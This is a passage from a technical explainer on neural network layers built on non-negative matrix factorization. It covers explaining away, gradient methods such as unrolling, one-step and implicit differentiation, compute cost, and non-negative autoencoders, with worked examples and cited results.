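The multiplicative rule halves the amount of $b$ at every step. FISTA reduces it more slowly at first, but at the sixth step its momentum would make the amount negative, so relu sets it to exactly zero.

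### Explaining away

In all three columns, $b$ loses its amount because $a$ accounts for the pixel they share. Statisticians call this explaining away, where evidence for one cause lowers the belief in another. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a lawn that could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn is as wet as before.

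The three pixels can stand for the roof, the lawn, and a flower bed that only the sprinkler reaches, in that order. Part $a$ is then rain, and part $b$ is the sprinkler. If only the lawn is wet, the input is $(0,1,0)$, both parts score 1, and the code is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. If the roof is wet as well, the input is $(1,1,0)$. The score of $b$ is still 1, because $b$ does not include the roof, but its amount in the code drops from $\tfrac13$ to zero.

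The interaction becomes visible when one rearranges the update:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\big(\eta\, W_x^T x + (I - \eta\, W_x^T W_x)\,h\big)$$

The first term is the evidence from the input and stays the same throughout. The second carries the influence of the parts on one another. Rolfe and LeCun (2013), in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders*, call the matrix in front of $h$ the explaining-away matrix. In the example it is

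$$I - \tfrac13 \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac13 & -\tfrac13 \\ -\tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{bmatrix}$$

so each part lowers the other by a third of its own amount at every step. Two parts that share no pixels don't affect each other directly. Non-negative parts can only suppress one another, whereas in semi-NMF two parts that point in roughly opposite directions raise each other's amounts.

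A single dense unit cannot reproduce this behaviour, even with weights other than those of $b$. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the two scores. While both parts are active, the amount of $b$ is

$$h_b = \tfrac13 (2 s_b - s_a) = \tfrac13\,(-x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3)$$

and while only $b$ is active, it is

$$h_b = \tfrac12 s_b = \tfrac12\,(x_2 + x_3)$$

The roof pixel counts against the sprinkler in the first formula and has no effect in the second. A dense unit applies a fixed function to one weighted sum of the pixels, so it can't switch between two different sums.

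Vafaii and colleagues proved a similar result for noisy data with features that are either on or off. If two features overlap without being parallel, no single weighted sum followed by a fixed function gives the exact probability that one of them is present. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already shown that when there are more features than measurements, no one-pass encoder can recover all codes with few non-zero entries, though repeated refinement can come close. Neither result rules out replacing the whole block with an MLP, since its second layer can combine several hidden units into the right output. But then no single hidden unit has to represent the amount of $b$.

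Both of those works concern sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a language model's activations into features, usually in one pass. Vafaii and colleagues built an iterative alternative and tested it on artificial data with known features. When they removed the interactions between features, the method recovered them less well, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more.

However, better inference does not make up for bad parts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the one-pass encoder of a trained sparse autoencoder with FISTA and kept the autoencoder's learned features. The result still performed worse than a method that had learned its own features with FISTA. By the same reasoning, a PFC block can accurately compute how much of each part is present even when the parts are meaningless.

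### The first step is a ReLU layer

Starting from $h = 0$, there is no reconstruction yet, and the first update reduces to

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(\eta\, W_x^T x) = \eta\, \mathrm{relu}(W_x^T x)$$

This is a dense layer with no bias, scaled by the step size. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, proved a version that includes a bias. Add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the amounts to half the squared error, and take one step of size 1 from zero. The result is

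$$h_k = \max(0,\; w_k^T x - \lambda)$$

for each part $w_k$, so a negative bias plays the role of a penalty on using a part. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) contains the same derivation, and *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) uses the match between relu and this thresholding to analyse convolutional networks. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, go further and interpret whole architectures, transformers included, as optimization algorithms written out step by step.

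One step is enough if the parts have unit length and are perpendicular, as *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (2021) shows for a ReLU layer without bias or penalty. Non-negative parts are perpendicular only if no two of them share a pixel, and in that case the activation of one part doesn't change how much of another is needed.

With non-negative weights and inputs and no threshold, the first step is linear. Every score is already zero or more, so relu has no effect, and a block that stopped there would compute $\eta\, W_y W_x^T x$. The nonlinearity comes from the later steps, where suppression can push an amount below zero and relu clips it. A semi-NMF block can have negative scores, so relu can have an effect from the first step.

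The later steps may not help classification much. Denil encoded small patches of photographs with 1,600 learned patterns and trained a linear classifier on the codes. With FISTA, many iterations gave lower accuracy than a single one. The comparison favoured the single step, because Denil had tuned the settings for it, but it shows that a classifier can work well with a crude code. Interpretability is a stronger reason for further steps in a PFC block, because after one step the amounts $(0.667, 0.333)$ make it look as if an image of $a$ contains some $b$.

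Rolfe and LeCun's network is a close forerunner of the PFC block. It ran 11 iterations of a relu update, then used one matrix to reconstruct the input from the code and another to predict the class. But it learned its encoding weights and explaining-away matrix separately from the parts used for reconstruction. With 400 hidden units trained on MNIST, most units followed the inference rule closely, and their parts looked like pen strokes. Other units departed from the rule. Their parts looked like whole digits, they responded mainly to other units rather than to the input, and they suppressed one another until one class dominated.

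In a PFC block, no unit can depart from the rule in this way, because $W_x$ determines both the evidence for each part and all the interactions between parts. Anyone who can read $W_x$ can work out which parts compete and how strongly. The same constraint also limits what the layer can compute.

### What happens when the input gets brighter

The reconstruction $W_x h$ and the output $W_y h$ are both linear in the code $h$. The code is not linear in the input $x$, because relu determines which parts are active, but it does scale with the input's brightness. If $h$ is the best code for $x$, then $ch$ is the best code for $cx$ for any positive number $c$, and the output also scales by $c$. When inference starts from zero, this scaling holds after every step, because $\mathrm{relu}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$. When inference starts from some other fixed code, the scaling holds only once the updates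 have converged.

As a result, a PFC block cannot learn to label $(1,1,0)$ as dim and $(2,2,0)$ as bright. Whichever output is larger for one image is also larger for the other. Vogel lists this as a limitation. An MLP with biases can distinguish the two, for example with a hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1)$. A designer could avoid the limitation by adding a pixel that always equals 1, since the two inputs would then differ in more than scale.

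For many tasks the property is harmless or even useful, because a digit written in fainter ink is still the same digit. But if a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, brightness affects how confident the prediction looks. With the labels of the running example, the outputs for the two images are $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which give label A probabilities of 73% and 88%. Rolfe and LeCun avoided this by scaling every input to unit length and dividing the code by its own length before classifying. Scaling the input to sum to 1, as in the Bremen rule, also removes its overall brightness before inference begins.

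### When mixtures add up

A stronger property would be superposition: the output for a mixture equals the same mixture of the separate outputs,

$$f(\alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2) = \alpha_1 f(x_1) + \alpha_2 f(x_2)$$

for non-negative $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Vogel considers this desirable for separating recorded sounds, because a block that recognized each source alone would then also handle any mixture of them, and writes that NMF can potentially satisfy it. Two conditions together guarantee it for a squared-error block that runs to convergence without the cap coming into play:

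- No part is a weighted sum of other parts, with weights of either sign. Every input then has only one best code.
- No part in use for one input overlaps with the error left over from the other input. Here the error is $x - W_x h$, and a part overlaps with it if their product $w_r^T(x - W_x h)$ is not zero.

These conditions follow from the test for a best code, which requires that parts in use have zero overlap with the remaining error and that unused parts have zero or negative overlap. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ pass this test for $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $h_1 + h_2$ passes it for $x_1 + x_2$ exactly when the second condition holds. The condition always holds for inputs that the parts rebuild perfectly, because they leave no error. For example, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ have the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their sum $(1,2,1)$ has the code $(1,1)$.

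Superposition can fail for inputs that the parts rebuild poorly. The image $(1,0,0)$ has the best code $(\tfrac12, 0)$, and $(0,0,1)$ has $(0, \tfrac12)$. If superposition held, their sum $(1,0,1)$ would have the code $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, but its best code is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. At half strength, each part alone makes the middle pixel too bright, and both together make it twice as bright as one does, so inference lowers both.

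In an overcomplete block, the output for a sum of two images can differ from the sum of their outputs, even when every reconstruction is perfect. In the earlier example of two-pixel images with the parts $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the codes $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. These codes add up to $(1,1,0)$, but inference from zero gives the summed image $(1,1)$ the code $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. Both codes reconstruct the summed image exactly, but they give the same output only if the third column of $W_y$ equals the sum of the first two.

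## How the layer is trained and what it costs

NMF has its own rule for learning parts, so a PFC block could in principle do without backpropagation. One would solve for the code $h$ from the input $x$ and then apply NMF's learning update to both halves of the stacked matrix:

$$W_x \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\big(W_x - \eta\,(W_x h - x)h^T\big), \qquad W_y \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\big(W_y - \eta\,(W_y h - y)h^T\big)$$

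Here $y$ is the target. Vogel trained recurrent networks this way and found that the updates were enough for some simple sequence tasks but generally too weak for harder ones. One likely reason is that the rule for $W_x$ does not contain the target. The labels therefore affect only $W_y$, not which parts the block learns.

### What the labels add

In *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks*, the Bremen group compared local learning with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. A stack of convolutional NMF layers reached 32% using only the local NMF rule, and a similar stack reached 81.5% with backpropagation.

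The group explain the gap by sorting image features by whether they help identify the class and whether they are statistically dominant in the data. The local rule minimizes reconstruction error, so it keeps the dominant features, including those unrelated to the class. Each layer filters out more of the faint but useful features, until none reach the output. Backpropagation keeps the features that help identify the class, including the faint ones. The group argue this without measuring the kinds of features separately, but a small example shows how faint but useful features can be lost.

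Suppose the block has a single part and the images are $(3,1,0)$, with target 1, and $(3,0,1)$, with target 0. The part with the lowest reconstruction error is $(3, 0.5, 0.5)$. Its amount is 1 for both images, so the block's prediction is the same for both, whatever $W_y$ is. The part $(0,1,0)$ reconstructs the images much less accurately, with a total squared error of 19 instead of 1, but its amounts are 1 and 0, which equal the targets.

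With two parts there is no conflict, because the images themselves can serve as the parts. The local rule therefore does the most damage when there are few parts. It also does less damage on easier tasks. Rotermund and Pawelzik cite 97.8% on MNIST for a spiking network with a local rule, close to the 99.3% they reached with backpropagation. Spikes in that network travelled in both directions, so information about the label could presumably reach the lower layers.

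Backpropagation does not change the update rule for $W_y$, because $(W_y h - y)h^T$ is already the gradient of half the squared prediction error with respect to $W_y$. But it also passes the prediction error back through $h$ to $W_x$, so the parts in $W_x$ change whenever a different code $h$ would have predicted $y$ better.

### The combined loss

Vogel usually trains the block on a weighted sum of two mean squared errors,

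$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{prediction}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where the first compares $W_y h$ with the target and the second compares $W_x h$ with the input. By default the two have equal weight.

Once inference has converged, the reconstruction term needs no gradient through the inference steps. The code already minimizes the reconstruction error for the current parts, so the shift in the code caused by a small change in the parts has no first-order effect on that error. The remaining gradient is proportional to $(W_x h - x)h^T$, which is NMF's own learning update. The combined loss therefore adds a correction from the labels to NMF's update for the parts.

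One loss can outweigh the other even when both have equal weights. In the three-pixel example, the part $(3,0.5,0.5)$ has a prediction loss of 0.25 and a reconstruction loss of 0.17, while $(0,1,0)$ has losses of 0 and 3.17. With equal weights, the total loss is lower for $(3,0.5,0.5)$, even though that part cannot distinguish the images. The weight on the prediction loss, $\lambda$, has to exceed about 0.92 before $(0,1,0)$ has the lower total.

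The Bremen group trains its networks with a loss that adds half the squared error of the predicted class probabilities to the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. This loss has no reconstruction term, so only the inference steps tie the parts to the input.

### How gradients pass through repeated steps

Every inference step applies the same function, $h_{k+1} = g(h_k, x, W_x)$. Let $A$ be the derivative of $g$ with respect to $h$, and $B$ its derivative with respect to $x$. If both stay the same from step to step, the derivative of the code after $K$ steps is

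$$\frac{dh_K}{dx} = B + AB + A^2B + \dots + A^{K-1}B$$

The input enters at every step. The term $B$ is its effect in the last step, $AB$ is its effect in the second-to-last step carried forward through the last one, and so on. The derivative with respect to $W_x$ has the same form.

For the clipped gradient rule, while all parts are active,

$$A = I - \eta\, W_x^T W_x, \qquad B = \eta\, W_x^T$$

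so $A$ is the explaining-away matrix. The first term of the sum treats the block like a dense layer, and the later terms carry the influence of the parts on one another.

With the earlier parts $a = (1,1,0)$ and $b = (0,1,1)$, a step size of one third, and the input $(1,2,1)$, inference starting from zero reaches the correct code $(1,1)$ in one step, but the derivative takes many more to converge. The table shows the computed change in each amount per unit of extra brightness in the first pixel, for different numbers of steps that the gradient passes through.

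| Steps | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| 3 | 0.519 | −0.185 |
| 5 | 0.601 | −0.267 |
| 10 | 0.658 | −0.325 |
| No limit | 0.667 | −0.333 |

A brighter first pixel increases $a$, which then reduces $b$ by accounting for some of the input that $b$ had accounted for. With one step, the gradient omits the change in $b$ and includes only half of the change in $a$.

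### Unrolling every step

Vogel unrolls the $K$ steps of the inference procedure into $K$ layers that share the same weights, then backpropagates through all of them. This gives the exact gradient of the output after $K$ steps, whether or not the procedure has converged.

Training the layer takes extra memory because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step. Vogel tried to reduce this by running the first several steps without recording gradients and unrolling only the last ones. This improved efficiency in some cases but reduced accuracy in others.

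Geng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Is Attention Better Than Matrix Decomposition?*, raise a second objection, that gradients through many steps can be unstable. They assume that $g$ is a contraction, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two codes to at most a fraction $L_h < 1$ of what it was. The codes then converge to a single fixed point, and the size of the full gradient is at most proportional to

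$$\frac{1}{1 - L_h}$$

In the example with $a$ and $b$, $L_h$ is two thirds and this factor is 3. For two parts of unit length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the factor is 19. The overlap between parts that slows inference can therefore also make the gradients much larger.

### Using only the last step

Geng and colleagues address this by keeping only the first term of the sum, $B$, evaluated at the final code. Training software then records only one step, however many steps the forward pass takes.

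They tested this one-step gradient in Hamburger, a module designed to replace self-attention, the mechanism that lets each position in an image or text draw on all the others. Hamburger arranges an image's features as a matrix with one column per position and applies a learned linear map. It then factorizes the result with six rounds of Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates and applies a second learned linear map to the reconstruction $WH$. Unlike a PFC block, it solves for $W$ as well as $H$, starting from random values for every image. It doesn't store the parts in $W$ as weights, so there is no lasting set of them to inspect.

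Geng and colleagues tested the NMF module on PASCAL VOC, where the task is to label every pixel with the object it belongs to, and measured the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. The module averaged 77.8% with the one-step gradient and 77.0% with full unrolling, while a network without it averaged 75.7%. The best of five runs with the module scored 78.3% with the one-step gradient and 77.4% with full unrolling. Adding more terms to the one-step gradient made the results worse.

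The shortcut has weaker support from theory than from these results. The theory assumes a contraction, which has only one fixed point, but in a module that solves for both factors, doubling $W$ and halving $H$ turns one fixed point into another. Six rounds are well short of convergence, and running more of them at test time lowered the scores. The terms that the shortcut drops are small only when $L_h$ is well below 1, which is also when full unrolling is stable.

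*FactorizePhys* (Joshi, Agaian and Cho, 2024) later adapted the module to help estimate a person's pulse from video of the face. This version runs four to eight factorization steps without recording gradients. In a note in *hamburger pytorch*, an independent implementation, a developer reports, without giving numbers, that the module did no better than linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention.

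The Bremen group had derived a similar shortcut in 2019 for layers with learned parts. They treat the final code as a constant on the right-hand side of their multiplicative rule and differentiate that one update. With $\varepsilon = 1$, *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks* gives, in the notation used here,

$$\frac{\partial h_r}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{h_r w_{ir}}{(Wh)_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial h_r}{\partial w_{iq}} \approx \frac{h_r x_i}{(Wh)_i}\left(\delta_{rq} - \frac{w_{ir} h_q}{(Wh)_i}\right)$$

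where $\delta_{rq}$ is 1 if $r$ and $q$ are the same part and 0 otherwise. The first expression is part $r$'s current share of pixel $i$, so according to this approximation, extra brightness in a pixel goes to the parts in proportion to their shares.

Shares are never negative, so this gradient also can't capture how one part suppresses another. For the scaled parts $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the input $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$, the gradient gives changes of 1 and 0 for the two parts per unit of extra brightness in the first pixel, but the exact values are 1.5 and −0.5.

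The group write that using only the final states is "provably sufficient". The example shows that the approximate gradient can differ from the exact one, so this cannot mean that the two are always equal. Rotermund and Pawelzik tested a related simplification. Their original rule for spiking networks used codes from earlier moments, going further back in time for layers further from the output. They replaced these with the codes after the last spike and trained a small network to tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. Over 250 random starts, the failure rate did not change significantly. This is reassuring, but the task has only 16 possible inputs.

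For the squared-error rule, one can show that the one-step gradient points in a useful direction. Suppose inference has converged and no active part is a weighted sum of the others. Let $W$ contain only the active parts, and let $p$ be the derivative of the prediction loss with respect to their amounts. The exact gradient with respect to the input is $W(W^TW)^{-1}p$, the one-step gradient is $\eta W p$, and their inner product is

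$$\eta\, p^T (W^TW)^{-1} W^T W\, p = \eta\, \lVert p \rVert^2$$

This is positive unless $p$ is zero, so a small enough step against the one-step gradient lowers the loss. A similar calculation gives the same result for the gradient with respect to the parts. The guarantee holds for one input at a time. When training averages the gradients of many inputs, their errors can combine so that a step against the average does not lower the loss.

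### Solving for the gradient at the fixed point

Implicit differentiation gives the exact gradient without storing the steps. At convergence, another step leaves the code unchanged, so $h^* = g(h^*, x, W_x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = (I - A)^{-1} B$$

which is the limit of the sum above as the number of steps grows. The one-step gradient replaces the inverse with the identity matrix. For the clipped gradient rule, the formula becomes $(W^TW)^{-1}W^T$, where $W$ again contains only the active parts. The step size drops out, as it should, because it affects how fast the code converges but not where it ends up.

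This method makes the strongest assumptions about convergence. The code must have reached the fixed point, and no part may be on the verge of becoming active or inactive, because the derivative jumps there. The active parts must also be linearly independent, or the inverse does not exist. This can fail in an overcomplete layer, which may use more parts for one input than the input has pixels.

Any algorithm, including FISTA, can find the code because the gradient formula depends only on the final code. For each input, the backward pass solves one system of linear equations, with one unknown for each active part.

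In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) works with networks that are already trained. Fel's method CRAFT extracts the concepts an image classifier uses and estimates how important each one is. Implicit differentiation of an NMF is also useful in such post hoc work, where no weights are trained, because it shows how the amount of a concept depends on the activations.

### Keeping the weights non-negative

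A gradient step can push a weight below zero. After every update, Vogel sets any negative weight to zero.

The Bremen networks store a second matrix, $U$, whose entries may take either sign, and compute the weights from it in each forward pass:

$$w_{ir} = \frac{|u_{ir}|}{\sum_k |u_{kr}|}$$

The absolute value makes every weight non-negative, and the division makes each part sum to 1.

This replaced a more awkward scheme in which Rotermund and Pawelzik multiplied each weight by a factor slightly above or below 1, depending on its gradient, and then rescaled the parts. They divided all gradients by the largest one so that no factor could become negative, and kept every weight above a small minimum because a weight of zero could never grow again. They thought these constraints were hard to combine with standard optimizers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so they built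 their own. With $U$, the constraints no longer interfere with standard optimizers, and the later networks use Adam.

The two current methods, clipping and taking the absolute value, treat small weights differently. If a weight is 0.01 and the update subtracts 0.03, clipping sets the weight to exactly zero. With the absolute value, $u$ moves to −0.02, so the weight grows to 0.02 before rescaling. Clipping therefore produces many exact zeros, while the absolute value produces hardly any. These zeros matter for interpretation because the conditions for a unique factorization depend largely on pixels where a part is exactly zero.

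### Counting the cost

Each inference step takes two matrix products, one with $W_x$ and one with $W_x^T$. A dense layer of the same size needs only one, so $K$ steps take about $2K$ times as much computation as one dense pass.

For MNIST images of 784 pixels and a layer with 2,000 parts, one pass through a dense layer of the same size takes about 1.6 million multiplications. Ten inference steps take about 31 million, and 100 steps take about 314 million. Vogel used ten steps in one set of experiments to save computing time, and in one comparison accuracy was only slightly lower than with 50 to 100 steps. The Bremen layers usually use between 15 and 100 steps.

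After training, a layer with fewer parts than pixels can run with fewer multiplications. Computing $W_x^T W_x$ once and $W_x^T x$ once per input leaves each step with only one product, using the smaller matrix $W_x^T W_x$. With 300 parts and 784 pixels, a step takes 90,000 multiplications instead of about 470,000. With 2,000 parts, this method would increase the count from 3.1 million to 4 million.

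Full unrolling further increases the memory and time needed for training. The Bremen group compared an ordinary convolutional network, an NMF network with full unrolling, and the same NMF network with their one-step gradient. Full unrolling needed much more memory and time than the convolutional network. According to *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks*, the one-step gradient reduced memory use during backpropagation to that of the convolutional network and made the backward pass about 29 times faster than full unrolling. Accuracy was comparable in all three cases.

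These savings apply only to the backward pass. The forward pass still runs all its iterations, so a trained network is no faster to use. If an unrolled backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, a common rule of thumb, then making it 29 times faster makes a whole training step only about 2.8 times faster.

Vogel, who unrolls the steps, acknowledges that the PFC block is slower than an MLP and needs more memory during training, and does not propose it as a general replacement. The number of steps can be changed after training to trade some accuracy for speed. Vogel also suggests stopping early on inputs that converge quickly, but did not try it.

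Geng and colleagues report that their NMF module uses much less memory and time than self-attention. For an input with 128 by 128 positions and 512 numbers at each, self-attention used 5,253 megabytes of memory in training and took 242 milliseconds, while the NMF module used 202 megabytes and took 15.6 milliseconds. After training, self-attention took 82.2 milliseconds and the NMF module took 7.7. Self-attention compares every position with every other, about 268 million pairs here, and the factorization avoids this. A dense layer does not make these comparisons either, so replacing one with an NMF layer brings no similar reduction in memory or time.

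## Layers with non-negative weights and a single pass

A design that needs less computation keeps the non-negative weights but replaces the repeated inference steps with a second learned matrix, which turns the input into a code in one pass. The network is a non-negative autoencoder if it then rebuilds its input from the code, or an ordinary classifier with non-negative weights if it only predicts a label.

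### A learned encoder beside NMF

For a single input $x$, the two methods compute

$$\text{NMF:}\quad h = \arg\min_{h \ge 0} \lVert x - Wh \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x} = Wh$$

$$\text{Autoencoder:}\quad h = g(W_e x), \qquad \hat{x} = g(W_d h)$$

where $g$ is a function with no negative outputs, such as relu. The decoder matrix $W_d$ does the job of $W$, and its columns are the parts. The encoder matrix $W_e$ is new and, as *Audible Networks* points out, has no counterpart in NMF. Ayinde and Zurada, in *Constrained Autoencoders for Data Representation and Dictionary Learning*, describe the difference in the same way: a factorization has one matrix and solves for the code, while an autoencoder has two and learns to produce it. Encoding a new input takes one matrix product, against two for every inference step in a PFC block.

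Computing the code $h$ in a single pass loses a guarantee that NMF provides. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) notes that NMF's problem for $h$ is convex and can be solved efficiently. The solution fits the input at least as well as any other code. Training an autoencoder only makes reconstructions good on average over the training data, so another code may fit a particular input much better using the same parts.

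The loss matters most when parts overlap. For the earlier parts $a = (1,1,0)$ and $b = (0,1,1)$, an encoder with non-negative weights and no biases can still get every exact mixture right by taking the amount of $a$ from the first pixel and the amount of $b$ from the third, because no other part covers those pixels. But it then doesn't use the shared pixel, so it gives the image $(0,1,0)$ the code $(0,0)$, where iterative inference gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$.

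Now add a third part, $c = (1,0,1)$, so that every pixel belongs to two parts. If the image $a$ is to give $b$ an amount of zero, the encoding weights of $b$ must be zero on the first two pixels. If the image $c$ is to do the same, they must be zero on the first and third, which leaves nothing. A negative bias helps with single parts: $\mathrm{relu}(x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ is 1 for the image $b$ and 0 for $a$ and $c$. But it is also 1 for $a + c = (2,1,1)$, which contains no $b$. The formula that works for every mixture is

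$$h_b = \tfrac12(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

and it has a negative weight.

### Classifiers, autoencoders and Boltzmann machines

Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, attributed the opacity of neural networks partly to terms that cancel inside them. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, removed that cancellation from a classifier by keeping its weights non-negative. They trained it on MNIST digits and Reuters news articles, and compared its patterns with those of principal component analysis and NMF. The classifier was an MLP with softmax outputs and no decoder, so its hidden patterns did not have to add up to the input. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, write that the hidden units picked out characteristic pieces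 of digits and meaningful features of the articles, but that accuracy was slightly lower. They add that the method was hard to extend to deep networks because training started from random weights.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders one layer at a time, stacked them, and put a softmax classifier on top. They did not forbid negative weights but added a penalty to the loss,

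$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} f(w_{ij}), \qquad f(w) = \begin{cases} w^2 & w < 0 \\ 0 & w \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

together with a term that keeps each hidden unit's average activity near 5% of its maximum. With 196 hidden units trained on MNIST, the parts looked like strokes and dots, while an autoencoder without the sign penalty learned blurred digits and large pieces of digits. On the ORL faces, where plain NMF tends to find whole faces, many parts combined an eye, a nose or a mouth, and a larger $\alpha$ broke the faces into smaller pieces.

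The autoencoder also rebuilt test digits with a lower error than NMF, 1.88 against 2.81. Its decoder had biases and a sigmoid, which squeezes every output into the range 0 to 1, and this probably suits images that are mostly black or white. The lower error therefore does not show that the encoder found better codes than a solver would.

A squared penalty has little effect on weights just below zero, so many small negative weights remain. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (Ayinde and Zurada, 2018) added a penalty on the absolute value of negative weights, which pushes all but the smallest toward zero with almost equal force. The learned strokes became smaller and sharper, and most weights ended up non-negative.

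Nguyen and colleagues applied the squared penalty to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off hidden units that learns to generate data like its training data. Each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on one weighted sum of the input, so encoding again takes one pass. The machine learned simple strokes from MNIST and recognizable facial features from Lee and Seung's photographs and the ORL faces. It used only about 150 hidden units on MNIST, however many they provided.

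The parts it learned from text were less clean. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 9,394 news items and consider the top words of each unit coherent. But the top four words of the unit they labelled "1998 Winter Olympics" are "butler", "richard", "nagano" and "inspector". These words mix two news topics, since Nagano hosted the games and Richard Butler led the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq.

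The table compares the classification accuracy of these networks with that of the same kind of network without the sign penalty. NORB consists of photographs of toys in five categories. Nguyen and colleagues fed the codes to two classifiers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method.

| Source | Data | With penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | MNIST | 97.9% | 97.3% |
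| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | NORB | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | Reuters | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| Ayinde and Zurada | MNIST | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Ayinde and Zurada | NORB | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MNIST, support vector machine | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MNIST, nearest neighbours | 97.7% | 97.3% |

On images, the penalty raises or lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point or less. On MNIST, it raised accuracy in one experiment and lowered it in another, although both came from the same research group and used nearly the same architecture. NMF codes scored 96.8% with the support vector machine, clearly worse than either Boltzmann machine, but with nearest neighbours they scored 97.4% and were not clearly worse.

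These figures are weak evidence about strictly non-negative networks, because a penalty leaves some negative weights in place. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalized only the softmax layer during the final training on labels, and 5.76% of the weights in the first layer then became negative. Ayinde and Zurada acknowledge in their overview that such methods discourage cancellation rather than eliminate it, in order to keep accuracy high.

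### Taking a sound apart

In *Audible Networks*, Burred and Cella strictly enforce non-negativity by setting all negative weights in the encoder and decoder to zero after random initialization and after every training step. They use no biases. They are mainly interested in interpreting the decoder, but training was much more stable when they constrained the encoder too.

Each network is trained on a single recording's spectrogram, which is a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Overfitting is desirable because the aim is to separate this one sound into its parts. In the simplest deep version, the encoder reduces each moment to nine values and then to three, and the decoder expands these back to nine and then to the full set of frequencies. The inner layers use ReLU, and the output layer uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

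Burred and Cella tested this network on a mixture of three repeated trumpet notes, two lower trumpet notes and three bursts of noise. The three innermost units traced the loudness of the three sources over time. The outer decoder weights formed nine spectra, and the inner weights showed how much each source contributed to each spectrum. The noise unit contributed only to the one spectrum that contained noise. Both trumpet units contributed to another spectrum that contained a single frequency, so a reader could see that the two notes shared that frequency.

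A listener can play any spectrum separately. The software computes that spectrum's share of the reconstruction at each moment and frequency, and multiplies the original recording by that share. The shares add up to one, so the separated sounds add up exactly to the original. The sounds from a poor decomposition would too, so the exact sum is not evidence that the network found the right parts.

Changing the inner weights can give a trumpet spectrum the rhythm of the noise bursts, or silence two sources and leave the third. Shuffling whole columns of weights changes the timbre but keeps roughly the same number of sound events. Replacing the weights with random numbers usually makes the sound denser, because many of the learned weights are zero and the random ones are not. Burred and Cella support these claims with plots and sound examples rather than measurements of how well the sources were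 separated.

Every inner layer of these networks is linear, because the weights and inputs are non-negative and there are no biases, so relu never clips anything. This makes it easy to trace a source through the layers, because its contributions add up. But the two decoder matrices also multiply out to a single matrix with three columns, so before the softplus, the network can fit the sound no better than NMF with three parts. The reconstruction error does not determine how those three columns divide into nine spectra, and some of the nine were near-duplicates. With three decoder layers, of 3, 6 and 12 units, Burred and Cella had to add a sparsity penalty to keep the spectra varied, and they report that deeper networks became increasingly hard to tune.

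### More input can only raise the output

Biases and nonlinearities let a network with non-negative weights compute more than linear functions, but if no activation function ever decreases, raising any input can never lower any output. Wang, Powell and colleagues proved this in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* The proof goes layer by layer. Raising an input raises each weighted sum or leaves it unchanged, and adding the bias and applying the activation function preserve that order, so the next layer's inputs are also at least as large as before.

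Such a network cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its output would have to rise from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then fall at $(1,1)$, but increasing an input can never lower the output. For the same reason, no unit can respond only to a middle range of brightness. If a handwritten 8 covers all the ink of some 3, the 8 scores at least as high as the 3 for the class "3".

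Biases alone do not remove the restriction, since the theorem allows them to take any value. A single negative weight can be enough, as Wang and colleagues show for XOR. In the output layer, for example,

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

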